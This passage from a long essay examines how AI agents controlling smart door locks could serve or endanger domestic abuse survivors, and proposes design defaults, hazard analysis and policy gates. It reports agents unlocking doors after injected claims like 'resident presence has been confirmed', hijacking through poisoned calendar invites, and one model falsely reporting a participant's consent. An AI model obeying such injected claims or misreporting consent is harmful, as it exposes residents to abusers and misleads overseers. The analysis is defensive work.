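Video has similar gaps. *Aligning First, Then Fusing* (2025) describes XD-Violence, a standard collection for training violence detectors, as 217 hours of video from sources such as films and YouTube. *ExtrAnom* (Sangeeta, Dogra and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 1,001 real videos, half of them showing crimes against women such as stalking, harassment and kidnapping. A model trained on an older collection misclassified about 66% of the new videos, compared with 15% of the old ones. It also got people's gender wrong in 67% of the new videos, so it would be little use for identifying who was attacking whom. *Can We Anticipate Violence?* (2026) reports that existing methods mostly identify violence once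 it is visible. By then, an access agent's decision about the lock may be too late.

### Victims who look like aggressors

People make these mistakes too, even with more information than an assistant has. A police officer who arrives after a fight may find two injured people who give different accounts of what happened. If a woman scratched her partner while he was holding her down, his injuries may be easier to see than hers. She may be shouting while he is calm and polite. Officers sometimes conclude that the victim was the aggressor, and she may then be arrested or ordered to stay out of her own home.

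Software that reads the officers' notes can repeat the confusion. *Automated Analysis of Domestic Violence Police Reports to Explore Abuse Types* describes a program that extracts types of abuse and injury from written reports. In 12 of the events the researchers checked, it recorded a victim's self-defence as abuse. In one report, a woman pushed a man back after he pushed into her, and the program counted both pushes as abuse. It also listed several suspects' injuries as victims' injuries. The researchers considered it accurate enough to identify trends across many events. A dozen such errors hardly affect those trends, but a single one could lead a system that controls a woman's front door to treat her as the abuser.

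Some abusers make abuse harder to recognise by presenting themselves as the victim. In experiments by Harsey and Freyd (2020), summarised by Lyu and colleagues, observers who saw a perpetrator do this found the victim less believable and more responsible for what had happened, and the perpetrator less abusive.

The apology-letter test suggests that language models have a related weakness. When the boyfriend said he wanted to track the woman for her protection, the five less consistent models declined to write the letter 67% of the time. When he said a former partner had cheated on him, they declined 45% of the time, the same as when he claimed only to love her, even though a former partner's cheating doesn't justify tracking a new one.

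An abusive man can tell the assistant, "She attacked me and I'm frightened, so delete her code." A survivor might say the same thing, and the assistant couldn't tell them apart from the words alone. Asking more questions helps less than it seems to, because the man can see which answers lead to a refusal and try again with better ones. As the account holder, he may also have camera clips and months of entry records to support his story.

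### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector examines 10,000 household disputes, of which 100 (1%) involve abuse. It catches 90% of the abusive disputes and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. It therefore raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are right. The detector is good, but most of its alarms are false because harmless disputes are so much more common than abusive ones.

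The result changes a great deal if abuse is more common in disputes that involve a lock than in domestic disputes generally. That seems likely, since couples rarely delete each other's door codes over minor disagreements. The table uses the same hypothetical detector and changes only the share of disputes that involve abuse.

| Disputes involving abuse | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Abusive disputes missed |
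|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 100 |
| 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 89% | 300 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 500 |

Nobody has measured which row is closest to reality. When Prakash and colleagues screened 1,133 members of an online panel to recruit for their survey, they identified 12.4% as survivors of technology-facilitated abuse. That is a share of people, over an unstated period, so it can't be read as a share of disputes. The figure still suggests that a maker with a million customers should expect many of them to be survivors.

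The hypothetical detector is also more accurate than any tested in a home. If it caught 75% of abusive disputes and wrongly flagged 25% of the others, only 3% of its alarms would be correct in the first row of the table, and 56% in the third. It would probably become less accurate with use, because abusers could learn what triggers an alarm and avoid doing it.

A correct alarm shows that there is abuse but not who is responsible, which is harder to determine. If 40% of the 2,700 correctly flagged requests in the third row came from survivors trying to remove an abuser, an agent that refused every flagged request would turn away 1,080 survivors. If it instead tried to identify the abuser and was right in 90% of the 2,700 cases, it would treat 270 victims as abusers.

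### Warnings, offers of help and delay

Detection is much easier to justify when the agent does something mild in response. In the first row of the table, 585 households might see a domestic abuse helpline number. This would be a small annoyance for 495 of them, but for the other 90 it could be the first sign that someone outside the home would take the problem seriously. An assistant is available at midnight, and it may notice a pattern of small restrictions before the person subjected to them recognises it as abuse. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the apology letter, so current models can respond reliably to at least one familiar form of control.

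Bailo, Nittari and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in intimate partner violence risk pathways*, make a similar case for institutions. They think the useful question is whether AI can help clinics, police and social services notice and act on scattered signs of escalation, not whether it can predict individual killings. In those settings a trained person can look into an alarm before anything happens, but a lock has no one to do this.

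How many errors are tolerable depends on what follows from an alarm. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is right, *B* the benefit of acting when it is right, and *C* the harm of acting when it is wrong. Acting does more good than harm on average when

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

The values below are invented, but they show how far apart the thresholds can be.

| Action after an alarm | Harm if wrong (*C*) | Benefit if right (*B*) | Alarms that must be right |
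|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number privately | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Hold the deletion of a code for an hour | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Shut out the person the agent believes is the abuser | 180 | 20 | 90% |

An alarm that is right 15% of the time would justify only offering the helpline number. At 67%, it would also justify the delay. Even the 89% in the third row of the earlier table would not justify shutting someone out, because the agent also has to identify the right person. If it does that nine times in ten, it would be right about both the abuse and the person only about 80% of the time, and a mistake could put a victim on the street at night. Letting the agent shut someone out also helps less than it first appears, since a survivor who controls the account can ask for the removal herself.

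The values would differ between homes. An hour's delay might save the woman at the shops from a lock-out, but it could be disastrous for a woman whose violent husband is driving towards the house with a working code. A helpline number is only a minor annoyance if the right person sees it. But if the system reads it aloud in the kitchen, or saves it in a history that both partners can open, an abusive partner might learn that the victim had been asking for help. Survivors raised fear of retaliation 72 times in their comments on the chatbots' advice. Automatic calls to the police carry a more serious version of the same risk.

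A maker could avoid exposing a victim by showing the same helpline number to everyone who changes a lock's list of users. Her abuser would learn nothing from seeing it, and the assistant would not need to detect abuse.

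## Defaults the evidence supports

An access agent that cannot tell who is abusing whom needs defaults that work reasonably well no matter who gives the orders. Designers and regulators have published advice on part of this problem. Most of it covers connected devices in general and does not address AI agents, so applying it to an AI that controls a front door requires some inference.

### Published design proposals

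Partners, parents, children, carers and friends can invade one another's privacy. Levy and Schneier (2020), in *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, treat these "intimate threats" as a single class. Such attackers can pick up the victim's phone and often know the answers to her security questions. Some believe they are looking after her. Levy and Schneier cite a review of 40 academic analyses of smart home security. Those analyses anticipated 29 kinds of attacker but almost never included a domestic abuser.

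Levy and Schneier point out that the buyer of a device is not its only user. They advise designers to protect the other users too, and to prompt people from time to time to check what they are sharing, because couples break up and children grow up. They also favor an "access trail", which shows people who has looked at their data. In Norway, for example, anyone can look up another person's salary, but that person can see who did so. Slupska and Tanczer proposed a similar feature for locks. The man in the opening example could still read the woman's entries, but she would be able to see that he had done so.

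Levy and Schneier are cautious about cutting off an abuser's access. If it suddenly disappears, he learns that the victim no longer trusts him, and she has no innocent explanation. They call this the "blank slate" problem. Their example is the iPhone, which at the time announced in a chat that one person had stopped sharing their location with the other. They favour changes that people can make discreetly, but this is hard with a door, because the abuser will find out that his code has stopped working when he tries to get in.

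*Coercive Control Resistant Design*, by Burne James, Franklin and colleagues at IBM (2019), gives product designers a set of checklists. IBM's *Design Principles to Combat Domestic Abuse* (2020) presents the same advice as five principles: diverse design teams, privacy and choice, combating gaslighting, stronger security, and technology that people can use without being especially confident with it. The 2019 guide lists remotely locking and unlocking doors as one way to gaslight someone, which means manipulating them into doubting their own memory.

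Several of IBM's suggestions apply directly to locks. It says products should make it obvious who did what and when and, where appropriate, let someone who is physically present override a remote command. It also suggests giving family members an easy way to join or leave a shared service, so that they control it jointly.

The 2019 checklist goes further and calls for notifying all users whenever someone changes or operates a shared device. Burne James and colleagues admit that this may seem to contradict their privacy advice. In one of their invented examples, a controlling woman learns from a shopping app that her partner has bought clothes, and she restricts his access to money for a week. If the same rule applied to a lock, she would get an alert every time he opened the door.

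In Australia, eSafety (2024) told technology companies that cheap changes, such as a light or sound when a feature turns on and access logs that are easy to find, could significantly reduce the misuse of smart devices. Its 2026 guidance notes that many devices have no accessible list of who can use them and don't visibly show which other devices they exchange data with. Displaying these connections could show a woman that an AI assistant has access to her front door.

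The regulator eSafety makes its firmest requests about cars. Its *Design failures make smart cars a new weapon for violent partners* calls for a simple way to revoke all access and transfer ownership during a separation, without contacting the other party. It also calls for logs that people can export as evidence. Both requests would make sense for locks, but a mistake with a lock could leave someone with nowhere to sleep.

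There is little evidence about how well these measures work. UKRI's *Investigating the impact of technology on domestic abuse*, a summary of Kieron Turk's research project at Cambridge, says that many researchers have described the abuse but very few have tried to solve it. The project set out to design a smart home system that would let a victim regain access to devices and revoke the abuser's access. Such a system would still need a way to identify which of two residents was the victim.

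### Four rules for disputed access

Current products mostly obey the account owner. People find this rule easy to understand, and a woman who owns the account can revoke a violent former partner's access at any hour without having to prove to the software that she is telling the truth. But the rule fails in the opening case, because the lock obeys the man who owns the account and shuts out his wife, whom he has no legal right to exclude.

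Treating residents equally is closer to the law on spouses and joint tenants, and it counters an imbalance that begins before any quarrel. Levy and Schneier report Geeng and Roesner's finding that people in charge of smart home devices often didn't consult others in the home because they "did not consider them equal decision-makers". But equal treatment also gives a violent husband who lives in the home either the power to remove his wife or a veto over his own removal.

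If an access agent favoured whoever reported abuse, abusers would soon learn to report first. If the man in the hotel said that his partner had attacked him, the agent would lock her out within seconds and then treat her objections as those of an accused abuser. This default could protect real victims, who may be killed if they are disbelieved and often have no proof beyond their own word. California judges can already grant a temporary restraining order on one person's testimony, but an access agent lacks the courts' safeguards: a judge can ask questions, the accused can answer at a later hearing, and lying under oath is a crime.

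A system could also refuse to change anyone's access without a court order, which leaves the decision to a judge who can hear both sides. This is excessive for visitors, since nobody should need a judge to cancel a babysitter's code. If the rule covers only residents, it prevents the lock-out in the opening case. But it doesn't protect a woman whose husband has threatened to kill her and is driving home with a working code.

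Different powers over a door need different rules. The account owner can reasonably decide about visitors and everyday locking, but all residents should be equally able to enter. Someone who reports abuse should get immediate help that doesn't involve locking anyone out. Removing a resident against their will should normally require a court order.

The table lists seven defaults based on this evidence. The middle column gives published proposals and existing rules, and the last gives what has to be inferred from the evidence on abuse, building safety and law.

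| Default | Published proposal or existing rule | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving never depends on software | Free egress codes; IBM on local overrides | Covers every home's exit door, with no setting to turn it off |
| One resident cannot remove another's entry alone | Slupska and Tanczer on approval by all users; IBM on joint control | Covers residents' entry only, so visitors are easy to remove |
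| The system enforces a valid exclusion order | SB 50, in part; eSafety on cars | Covers every home lock, after a person has checked the order |
| People learn of changes to their own access, unless a protection request forbids it | Burne James and colleagues on notifying all users; SB 50's ban on telling a perpetrator | Only the resident affected gets a notice, and refused requests stay private |
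| Entry logs are not open to every user | Levy and Schneier on protecting location data from intimates | Separates people's movements from changes to the settings |
| The agent does not decide who is guilty | Burne James and colleagues on controlling responses | The agent may judge a request, but not the person making it |
| Offers of help are private | eSafety on the danger if an abuser discovers that someone is seeking help | Everyone gets the same message, and shared history omits any reply |

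### Leaving and coming in

The easiest default to defend is that anyone inside can always open the door and leave. A survivor protecting herself from someone outside doesn't need to trap anyone inside, so she loses nothing by it. It does cause problems for people caring for a relative who wanders, and for householders whose thumb-turn is beside a glass panel that a burglar could break. A door chime or stronger glass would solve much of this. The settings should not offer an exception, because an abuser could claim one as easily as a carer.

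A mechanical thumb-turn also protects people if someone hijacks the assistant. eSafety mentions researchers who used "poisoned" calendar invitations to hijack smart devices and later turn off lights and open blinds. A partner who shares the household calendar might try the same attack on a lock, but the thumb-turn would still work.

A default that stops one resident from removing another's access is more contentious. The argument for it is that wrongly removing access usually does more harm than wrongly leaving it in place. If a man deletes a woman's code while she is at the shops, she could have nowhere to stay within the hour, whereas leaving her code active for a week of ordinary separation does him little harm. The exception is when a resident is violent, because the default keeps that person's code active too.

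The default also gives some people more protection than the law does. In England, an unmarried partner with no share in the home may have no right to stay, yet under this default the owner could not delete their code immediately. A notice period would help. The owner could set an end date for the code, and the system would immediately tell the other person. If that person objected, the code would keep working until the owner produced a court order or other proof of the right to exclude them. Some lodgers would object in bad faith and stay an extra week or two, which is unfair to the landlord but seldom dangerous.

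The system also needs a record of who lives in the home. That record shouldn't depend on the account owner, since an abuser could list his wife as a guest. People could instead state whether they live there when they accept an invitation to use the lock. A friend staying for a month might falsely claim to live there and become hard to remove. Those harmed would include survivors who had taken in someone they came to fear.

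A resident may agree to give up a code under pressure. Levy and Schneier note that a website probably cannot detect when someone is logging in under threat of violence. Similarly, a woman might press "approve" with her husband standing over her. Her approval should therefore come from her own phone, and she should be able to reverse it for some days. The agent should not report her approval for her, since a model in the Muses-Bench tests falsely reported that a participant had agreed.

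These defaults do little good if only the agent follows them, because the man can still use the lock's app. The restriction has to apply in the lock's own software or in the hub, so that it covers the app, the voice assistant and the chatbot.

### Orders and accusations

A court order is the clearest reason to remove a resident from the system, and the default should be to end all of that person's access. Burne James and colleagues describe an invented couple in which Jessica gets a restraining order against Sue, who set up the smart speaker. Sue stays logged in and plays threatening messages through it. For a lock, the system should end the removed resident's remote commands, view of the log and access through any assistant connected to their account.

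He may also look for other ways to watch her. eSafety cites a finding by the New South Wales Crime Commission that many customers bought a tracking device in the days after a protection order came into force. Removing his access to the lock's log will not stop him from buying a tracker, but leaving the log open would let him monitor her without one.

The main objection is that this default offers a way around the previous one. An abuser could send a forged order, an expired order, or a genuine one that forbids contact but does not cover the home. A language model may miss these problems. The agent can collect the order and explain what else is missing, but a trained person should check it with the court or the police before anyone loses a code. SB 50's deadline of two business days is too long for an emergency order, so makers would need staff who can do this at night.

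The lock should also record when a protection order ends and warn the protected person well before that date, because her partner may be entitled to come back once it passes. Restoring his code automatically at midnight would give her no time to ask the court to extend the order.

Without an order, the agent should not decide who is guilty. Burne James and colleagues warn technologists against casting themselves as saviours, and distinguish between ignoring abuse, controlling the victim and empowering her. If someone is manipulating a woman through social media, automatically reporting the abuse to the police would control her, while letting her receive a notice when someone changes her account would empower her. They say they are not specialists in domestic abuse, but survivors' fears about automatic calls to the police support their view.

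Crivellaro reports in *Smart cars being weaponised in domestic violence cases, warns eSafety Commission* that Australia's eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, says there should be an onus on car manufacturers to detect abuse. The first principle in eSafety's *Safety by Design foundations* is that the burden of safety should never fall solely on the user. This is a fair challenge to an agent that refuses to take sides, because refusing leaves things as they are, which usually suits whoever controls the account.

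The two positions are compatible if a suspicion of abuse leads only to mild action, because alarms are often wrong. A maker can look for signs of abuse across many homes, improve its product and offer help. The protections for entry and logs keep a neutral agent from serving only the account owner.

The agent can still refuse an openly abusive request. If a man says "lock her out so she learns her lesson", the agent can decline without knowing the history of the relationship. But this only stops abusers who are careless enough to reveal their intent, so it should never be the main protection.

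### Notices, records and offers of help

If a woman's code stops working, the system should tell her before she reaches the door. Such a notice would have helped the woman in the *New York Times* account whose code kept changing. Under the IBM checklist, every user would get the notice, but a controlling partner could then follow everything a woman did with the lock. Telling each resident about changes to their own access is enough.

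By contrast, the assistant should not tell other residents about requests it refuses. If a frightened woman asks it to delete her husband's code, and it declines because he lives there, telling him what she asked would put her in danger without having helped her. The same default means that the woman at the shops never learns that her partner tried to delete her code. Knowing about the attempt could have warned her, but keeping it from her does less harm than exposing a survivor's failed attempt.

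When someone removes a former partner or other visitor who lives elsewhere from a lock, the system should not notify that person by default. Whoever removes them should choose whether to send a notice. For example, a woman who removes a boyfriend who never lived with her should not have to alert him.

The published advice on logs has two competing aims. IBM wants a clear record of who did what, which helps a woman show that she is not imagining things, while Levy and Schneier want to protect location data from the people closest to her. Splitting the record largely meets both aims. Every resident could see who changed the settings, who has access and who has read the log, but only their own comings and goings.

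This would also stop the account owner from reading the log, all of which is open to them on most current products. Some owners would lose useful information. For example, a father might want to know that his daughter is home from school. Levy and Schneier praise License+, an app for the parents of new drivers, which shows a teenager's location only to the nearest city and stops after 100 hours of use. A lock could similarly send one "home safe" message on school days without showing when the daughter went out again.

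Survivors, too, would lose evidence they may need, such as proof that a husband came in at 3 a.m. The system could keep a sealed copy of everyone's entries for a few months and release it to the police or a court. Once an order excludes him, any use of his code would appear in his wife's own record, which she could export. Some women will not want an alert each time he tries his code. Burne James and colleagues note that alerts about a blocked caller can keep a survivor afraid after she has left, so she should be able to turn off the alerts and still keep the evidence.

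An agent must apply the log's access limits to its own answers. If the man cannot read his wife's entries, he should not be able to get the same information by asking whether the hall light came on at 11.40 p.m. or whether the house is empty, because the answers could reveal her movements.

Private requests for help need similar care, because eSafety warns that an abuser's behaviour may get worse if he learns that someone is seeking help. Levy and Schneier describe how Firefox first marked private browsing with a purple bar visible from across the room, then changed it to a small circle. Levy and Schneier would let people turn off any visible sign. A kitchen speaker that reads an answer aloud reveals much more than the purple bar did, so an assistant should send details to the phone of the person who asked and leave them out of shared history. If the abuser also reads that phone, this will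 fail, and a helpline number printed in a doctor's waiting room may be safer.

### The opening case in seven situations

The table shows how the defaults apply to the man's order to lock the front door and delete the woman's code, assuming that the couple are married and both live in the home, that she has a working code, and that the lock has a thumb-turn inside. In the last row, a landlord gives the order instead.

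| Situation | Lock the door? | Delete her code? | What the person giving the order learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is inside | Yes, since she can leave by hand | No | That the door is locked, but not that she is home |
| She is outside in winter | Yes, since her code still opens it | No | Nothing about where she is |
| A child is inside | Yes, if an adult who lives there can get in | No | Nothing about who is with the child |
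| A court order excludes him | No, because he can no longer give commands | No | Only that the request failed |
| A court order excludes her | Yes | Yes, once a person has checked the order | That her access has ended, but not where she is |
| The fire alarm is sounding | No, until the alarm is over | No | That the alarm is sounding, if he normally receives that alert |
| The landlord gives the order | No, for the door of her home | No, without the legal process for eviction | Nothing about her movements |

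In the first three rows, the agent gives the same answer to both commands without needing to find out where she is. This is useful because the agent might be wrong about who is at home, and checking could reveal her movements.

The winter row depends on her having a way in. If she had gone out with no key or code and left the door unlocked, the lock command alone would shut her out. When the system first registers residents, it should therefore make sure that each has a key or code that works without the man's help. The agent should not lock the door remotely while any resident lacks one.

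A small child may not be able to work the thumb-turn. The woman's code is then more important, because she may be the nearest adult who can get in. If the man says the child is alone, the agent should help him contact the woman, a neighbour or the emergency services. It should not open the door to a stranger on his word.

The defaults work against the woman when a court order excludes her from the home, even if her husband obtained it with a false story. The access agent must leave that mistake for the court to correct. If she is inside when her code stops working, she can still leave using the thumb-turn. The notice of the change should explain how to ask the court to reconsider and how to arrange to collect her belongings.

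Locking a door during a fire could delay a neighbour or a fire crew, although people inside could still get out if the thumb-turn works. The agent should leave the bolt where it is unless the residents have chosen automatic unlocking in advance.

### Keeping someone out before there is an order

Suppose a woman is at home and her husband, who also lives there, phones to say he is coming back to hurt her. No court has heard from either of them. She asks the assistant to delete his door code, and under these defaults it refuses. The same refusal protects the woman at the shops, but if the product offered nothing else, this woman's husband could still open the door.

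The simplest safeguard is a bolt on the inside that no app, code or outside key can open. It works at once, and the person using it doesn't need an account or proof. People inside can still leave as long as the bolt slides back by hand and everyone can reach it. A connected lock could include one, or the household could fit it separately. Published advice on local overrides lends some support to this approach, but making such a bolt a default on connected locks is an inference from that advice.

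An abuser can also bolt the door from inside while his wife is out, but he has to be in the house to do it, and she knows that someone is there. If he deletes her door code, he can lock her out of an empty house from another city for as long as he likes.

Suspending a resident's code remotely until morning is far milder than deleting it, because the hold expires by itself, but a person locked out overnight could still freeze. Some people will want the agent to suspend a husband's code this way when his wife is on her way home, since a bolt does not help her while she is out. But the man in the hotel could ask for the same hold in the same words.

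A remote hold adds less than it seems to, because people at home can already use the bolt. Suppose 100 people ask for a hold, 80 of them victims and 20 of them abusers, and that 72 of the victims and ten of the abusers are at home. Only the other eight victims and ten abusers would need a remote hold, so fewer than half of the people who need one would be victims, even though victims make most of the requests. Different numbers could reverse this result, but abusers who are away from home gain the most from a remote hold, because they can't use the bolt.

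A hold of a few minutes would be less dangerous. Between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., for example, the lock could wait two minutes after anyone entered a code and sound a quiet tone inside. A resident coming home late would have to wait outside, but a woman who was afraid would have time to bolt the door, call for help or leave by the back door. Because the wait would apply to everyone, it would not single anyone out and would partly avoid the blank slate problem. But someone followed home by a stranger needs the door to open immediately. The delay should therefore be optional and off by default, although a woman's husband might then ask why she had turned it on.

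The third option is to put her in touch with a person who can help. In California the police can seek an emergency order, and in England they can order a suspected abuser to leave. An officer can also go to the house. But police help takes time, and some survivors have good reasons to avoid the police. A domestic violence advocate may be easier to talk to, but cannot order anyone to stay away.

| | Inside bolt | Remote hold until morning | Referral to a person |
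|---|---|---|---|
| How fast it works | At once | Within seconds | Minutes to hours |
| Where she must be | At home | Anywhere | Anywhere with a phone |
| What she must show | Nothing | Nothing beyond her word | Enough to persuade someone |
| How an abuser could misuse it | Keep her out while he is inside | Keep her out of an empty home from far away | Lie to someone who can check |
| How it ends | Someone inside draws it back | It expires | An order expires or a court changes it |

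The agent should tell the woman at home to bolt the door and, at the same time, refer her to the police or an advocate. It can stay on the line while she reaches them and explain how to send a court order to the lock's maker as soon as she has one. The bolt can protect her for the night, but it doesn't change any right her husband may have to live there. It may not hold against a man prepared to break the door down, and it would slow an ambulance crew if she were hurt.

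When a woman is away from home, a remote hold is defensible only if someone outside the couple confirms the emergency. The lock maker's night staff could check that a police officer or a recognised victims' service supports the request, grant the hold for a few hours, and make sure that the person shut out has somewhere safe to go. They would not have to judge between the partners. An abuser could still deceive an officer, but that would be harder than deceiving a smart speaker. If her children are at home with a babysitter, she may do better to phone the sitter and ask them to bolt the door.

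If her husband is already in the house, these measures come too late, and she needs to get out. The thumb-turn has to work, and the lock must not chime, announce that the front door is open, or send an alert to his phone.

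## Testing the defaults

If a lock's maker adopted these defaults, the man's order to delete the woman's code should fail. Testing only that order proves little, because a lock that refused every request would also pass. Makers need testable claims about people who should lose access as well as people who should keep it.

### Four ways to get a door wrong

| Error | What counts as a failure | Example |
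|---|---|---|
| Wrongly locked in | Someone inside cannot open the exit door by hand | A remote command disables the thumb-turn |
| Wrongly locked out | A resident whom no valid order excludes has no working way in | The man deletes the woman's only code |
| Wrongly admitted | The door opens for someone with no right to enter | A husband's code still works after a court has excluded him |
| Wrongly informed | Someone learns what the defaults keep private, or gets false information about who has access | The assistant mentions that she left at 11.40 p.m. |

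These errors cover most of the defaults, but not the rule that the agent should not decide who is guilty. To test that rule, testers can send the same request from each partner and compare the answers.

Even a refusal can reveal information that should stay private. *Harness-MU* (2026), a system for agents with several users, includes instructions for wording refusals. They forbid telling a person that only a particular other user has access, because that reveals who is authorised. At home, "she asked me not to say" would be worse than "I can't help with that".

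A single score would hide the tradeoff between the errors. Suppose a test has 900 routine requests, 50 in which an abuser tries to remove a resident, and 50 in which a survivor has a valid order against a former partner. An assistant that obeys every request scores 95%, but it locks out 50 residents. An assistant that handles the routine requests and refuses every removal also scores 95%, but it leaves 50 dangerous former partners with working codes. Each type of error needs its own limit, and the limit for locking someone in should be zero.

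No single method finds all four errors. It makes sense to start on paper, where mistakes are easy to fix and can't hurt anyone, and to involve real households last.

| Step | Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hazard analysis | How a command could cause harm | How often it will |
| 2 | Checking every state of a small model | That a rule holds throughout the model | Anything about what the model omits |
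| 3 | Testing the policy gate | That the gate enforces its rules | That the rules are right |
| 4 | Fuzzing and household scenarios | How the whole product handles varied requests | How it handles requests unlike those tested |
| 5 | Abusability testing | How a determined partner could misuse it | How many partners will |
| 6 | Monitoring after release | Harms that nobody foresaw | Harms that nobody reports |

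### Hazard analysis of one command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. The method suits the opening case, where the lock, the app and the assistant would all work as their makers intended.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a resident spending the night outside. They then draw a diagram of who controls what. The man instructs the assistant, the assistant sends a command through the maker's servers, the lock changes, and he receives a report. The diagram shows that the command affects the woman but nothing carries her answer back to the assistant.

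Next, they take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA offers four possibilities, which for "remove this resident's access" look like this:

- **Someone gives the command when they shouldn't.** The man deletes the woman's code while she is at the shops.
- **Nobody gives it when it is needed.** A court has excluded a violent husband, but his code still works.
- **It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order.** The system closes the husband's account before giving his wife control of the lock, and her code disappears with it.
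- **Its effect lasts too long or ends too soon.** A suspension continues after the order behind it has expired, or ends while the order is still in force.

The last step is to look for what could make the woman's code disappear. The man might list her as a guest, the agent might take "her" to mean the cleaner, or the agent might record an approval that she never gave. Each cause leads to a testable requirement. For example, an account owner must not be able to change whether another person counts as a resident.

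STPA does not produce probabilities, and its results depend on who takes part. A team of engineers might list every network fault and never consider that a husband could be standing over his wife when she presses "approve". Domestic violence advocates should therefore join the analysis, before the design is settled.

### Checking all 128 states

Some of these requirements are simple enough to check completely. In a home with two residents, for example, each resident is inside or outside, and each either has permission to use the lock or has lost it. The bolt is locked or unlocked, the fire alarm is silent or sounding, and the network is up or down. These seven facts have two possible values each, which gives 2⁷ = 128 states, and a program can check them all almost instantly.

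One invariant to test is that anyone inside can open the door. Suppose a badly designed lock has no thumb-turn, so a resident can unlock the bolt only with an app. The app works only if the network is up and the resident has permission. A fire alarm wired to the lock also releases the bolt.

This design breaks the invariant in 19 of the 32 states where the bolt is locked and the alarm is silent, and in no others. The network is down in 16 of the 32, which traps anyone inside, and 12 of those 16 have someone inside. The network is up in the other 16, and in seven of those someone inside has lost permission.

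If the alarm reaches the lock through the network instead of a wire, the total rises to 31. In all 12 extra states, the fire alarm is sounding and the network is down, which could easily happen if the fire damages the router. With a working thumb-turn, the total is zero, because none of the seven facts affects whether someone can turn it.

Checking for lock-outs requires a slightly larger model, because the current one records whether a resident has permission but not why. Recording whether a valid court order excludes each resident brings the total to 512 states. In 224 of them, at least one person has lost permission with no order against them. To check whether the system can ever reach one of those states, a program can start with both residents permitted and no orders, try every command the rules allow, and repeat this from each new state until it finds no more.

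If the rules allow removal only under a valid order, the program never reaches any of the 224 states. Once the model lets orders expire, the program reaches some of them. For example, a husband whose order ended at midnight still has no code, because the defaults don't restore it automatically. The invariant was badly worded. It should forbid removing someone without an order, and a separate rule should set how and when access returns. A designer who finds this problem in the model can fix it before it affects any couple.

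The model leaves out a great deal, including children too small to work the thumb-turn, physical keys, jammed bolts and fear. "Permitted" means whatever the system has recorded, even if the man lied when he set it up. The model also assumes that commands come only from known devices, so it misses the kind of hidden control that Nino and colleagues demonstrated, which extends even to devices the household buys later.

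### Published checks of smart homes

Adding detail makes complete checks much harder. *Knox* (Menezes, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home with only 30 devices, each with four settings, which already has more than 10¹⁸ states. Knox avoids checking each one. It examines the home's routines, the lists of commands that run at set times or after certain events, and assumes the worst about anything unknown. In the researchers' tests, it missed no violations, and under 4% of the violations it reported were false alarms.

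Knox also checks for conflicts among any number of routines, since three routines can be safe in pairs but unsafe together. In one comparison, an older tool still missed up to 12.2% of the violations after the researchers extended it to check groups of three.

However, Menezes and colleagues assume that the hub and devices never fail, and their rules cannot express time. Knox could check that a bolt is never locked while a certain light is off, but not that a lodger's code keeps working for a week after notice.

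Earlier tools show why choosing the right rule matters. *IoTSan* (2018) describes a home with a single owner, Alice, and two apps. One changes the home's mode when Alice leaves, and the other unlocks the door whenever the mode changes. Together they unlock an empty house, although the second app's description suggested that it acted only on a user's request.

*Soteria* (2018) includes a rule that the door must be locked when a user is away or asleep. If the man is at his hotel and the woman is in the garden without a key, locking her out satisfies that rule. Another rule requires the door to unlock when there is smoke, which an abuser could exploit. A checker can prove that a system follows either rule, but it can't prove that a household would want the rule.

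### Why the check needs a policy gate

A checking program can list every command in a routine, but it can't list everything a language model might do after a long argument with a user. With a policy gate, it doesn't need to. It can assume that the model may propose any command at any moment, and test whether the gate ever lets through one that leads to a forbidden state. If the gate never does, the result holds no matter what a user persuades the model to propose.

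*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes at a front door. The study tested six configurations of four open-weight language models. Each configuration acted as the agent in charge of a home's locks, and another agent asked it to unlock the front door when the home's records did not authorise it to do so.

| What checked the request | Unauthorised requests that succeeded |
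|---|---|
| No rule | 87% |
| A one-line instruction to confirm that the resident is home | 91% |
| The full written policy, with access to the home's records | 25% |
| A separate language model acting as checker | 18% |
| A policy gate | 0% |

Under the full written policy, agents wrongly unlocked the door 183 times, and in 177 of those cases the agent had read the records that ruled out the request. With no rule, one model unlocked the door in 2 of 60 trials after a plain command, and in 53 of 60 when the message added an unsupported claim such as "resident presence has been confirmed".

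In another test with five policies, the gate stopped all 682 forbidden requests and allowed all 150 authorised ones. The researchers also tested it on 378,000 combinations of values for the front-door policy, and it approved exactly the 54 that met every condition. They sent no commands to a real lock.

Like Alexa's PIN rule, the gate was built to prevent wrongful unlocking, so it favors keeping the door locked. It refuses to unlock whenever a sensor reading is missing or out of date. If a maker applied that rule to a resident's own door code, a failed sensor could lock her out. Zhan and colleagues also let software change the policy automatically as long as the change makes unlocking harder. At home, that may be what an abuser wants. A household gate also needs rules for locking and removal, and it cannot treat a change as safe just because it makes unlocking harder.

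Rules that a language model drafts also need checking. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turned written policies into gate rules for customer-service agents. In a simulated airline, the share of record-changing actions that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. But automatic checks had to repair or reject 37% of the draft rules. One of them, based on "authenticate the user before any action", blocked the tools that perform authentication. Similarly, a rule to confirm residence before doing anything could block the step in which a woman on the doorstep shows that she lives there.

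Gates don't always improve results. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small fixed checks could make agents safer and more successful at their tasks, while *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from the gates it measured. A fixed rule can also be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends tests that exercise every rule, scenarios by independent writers, and mutation tests, in which testers deliberately break a rule to see whether the other tests detect the change.

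### Fuzzing with ordinary requests

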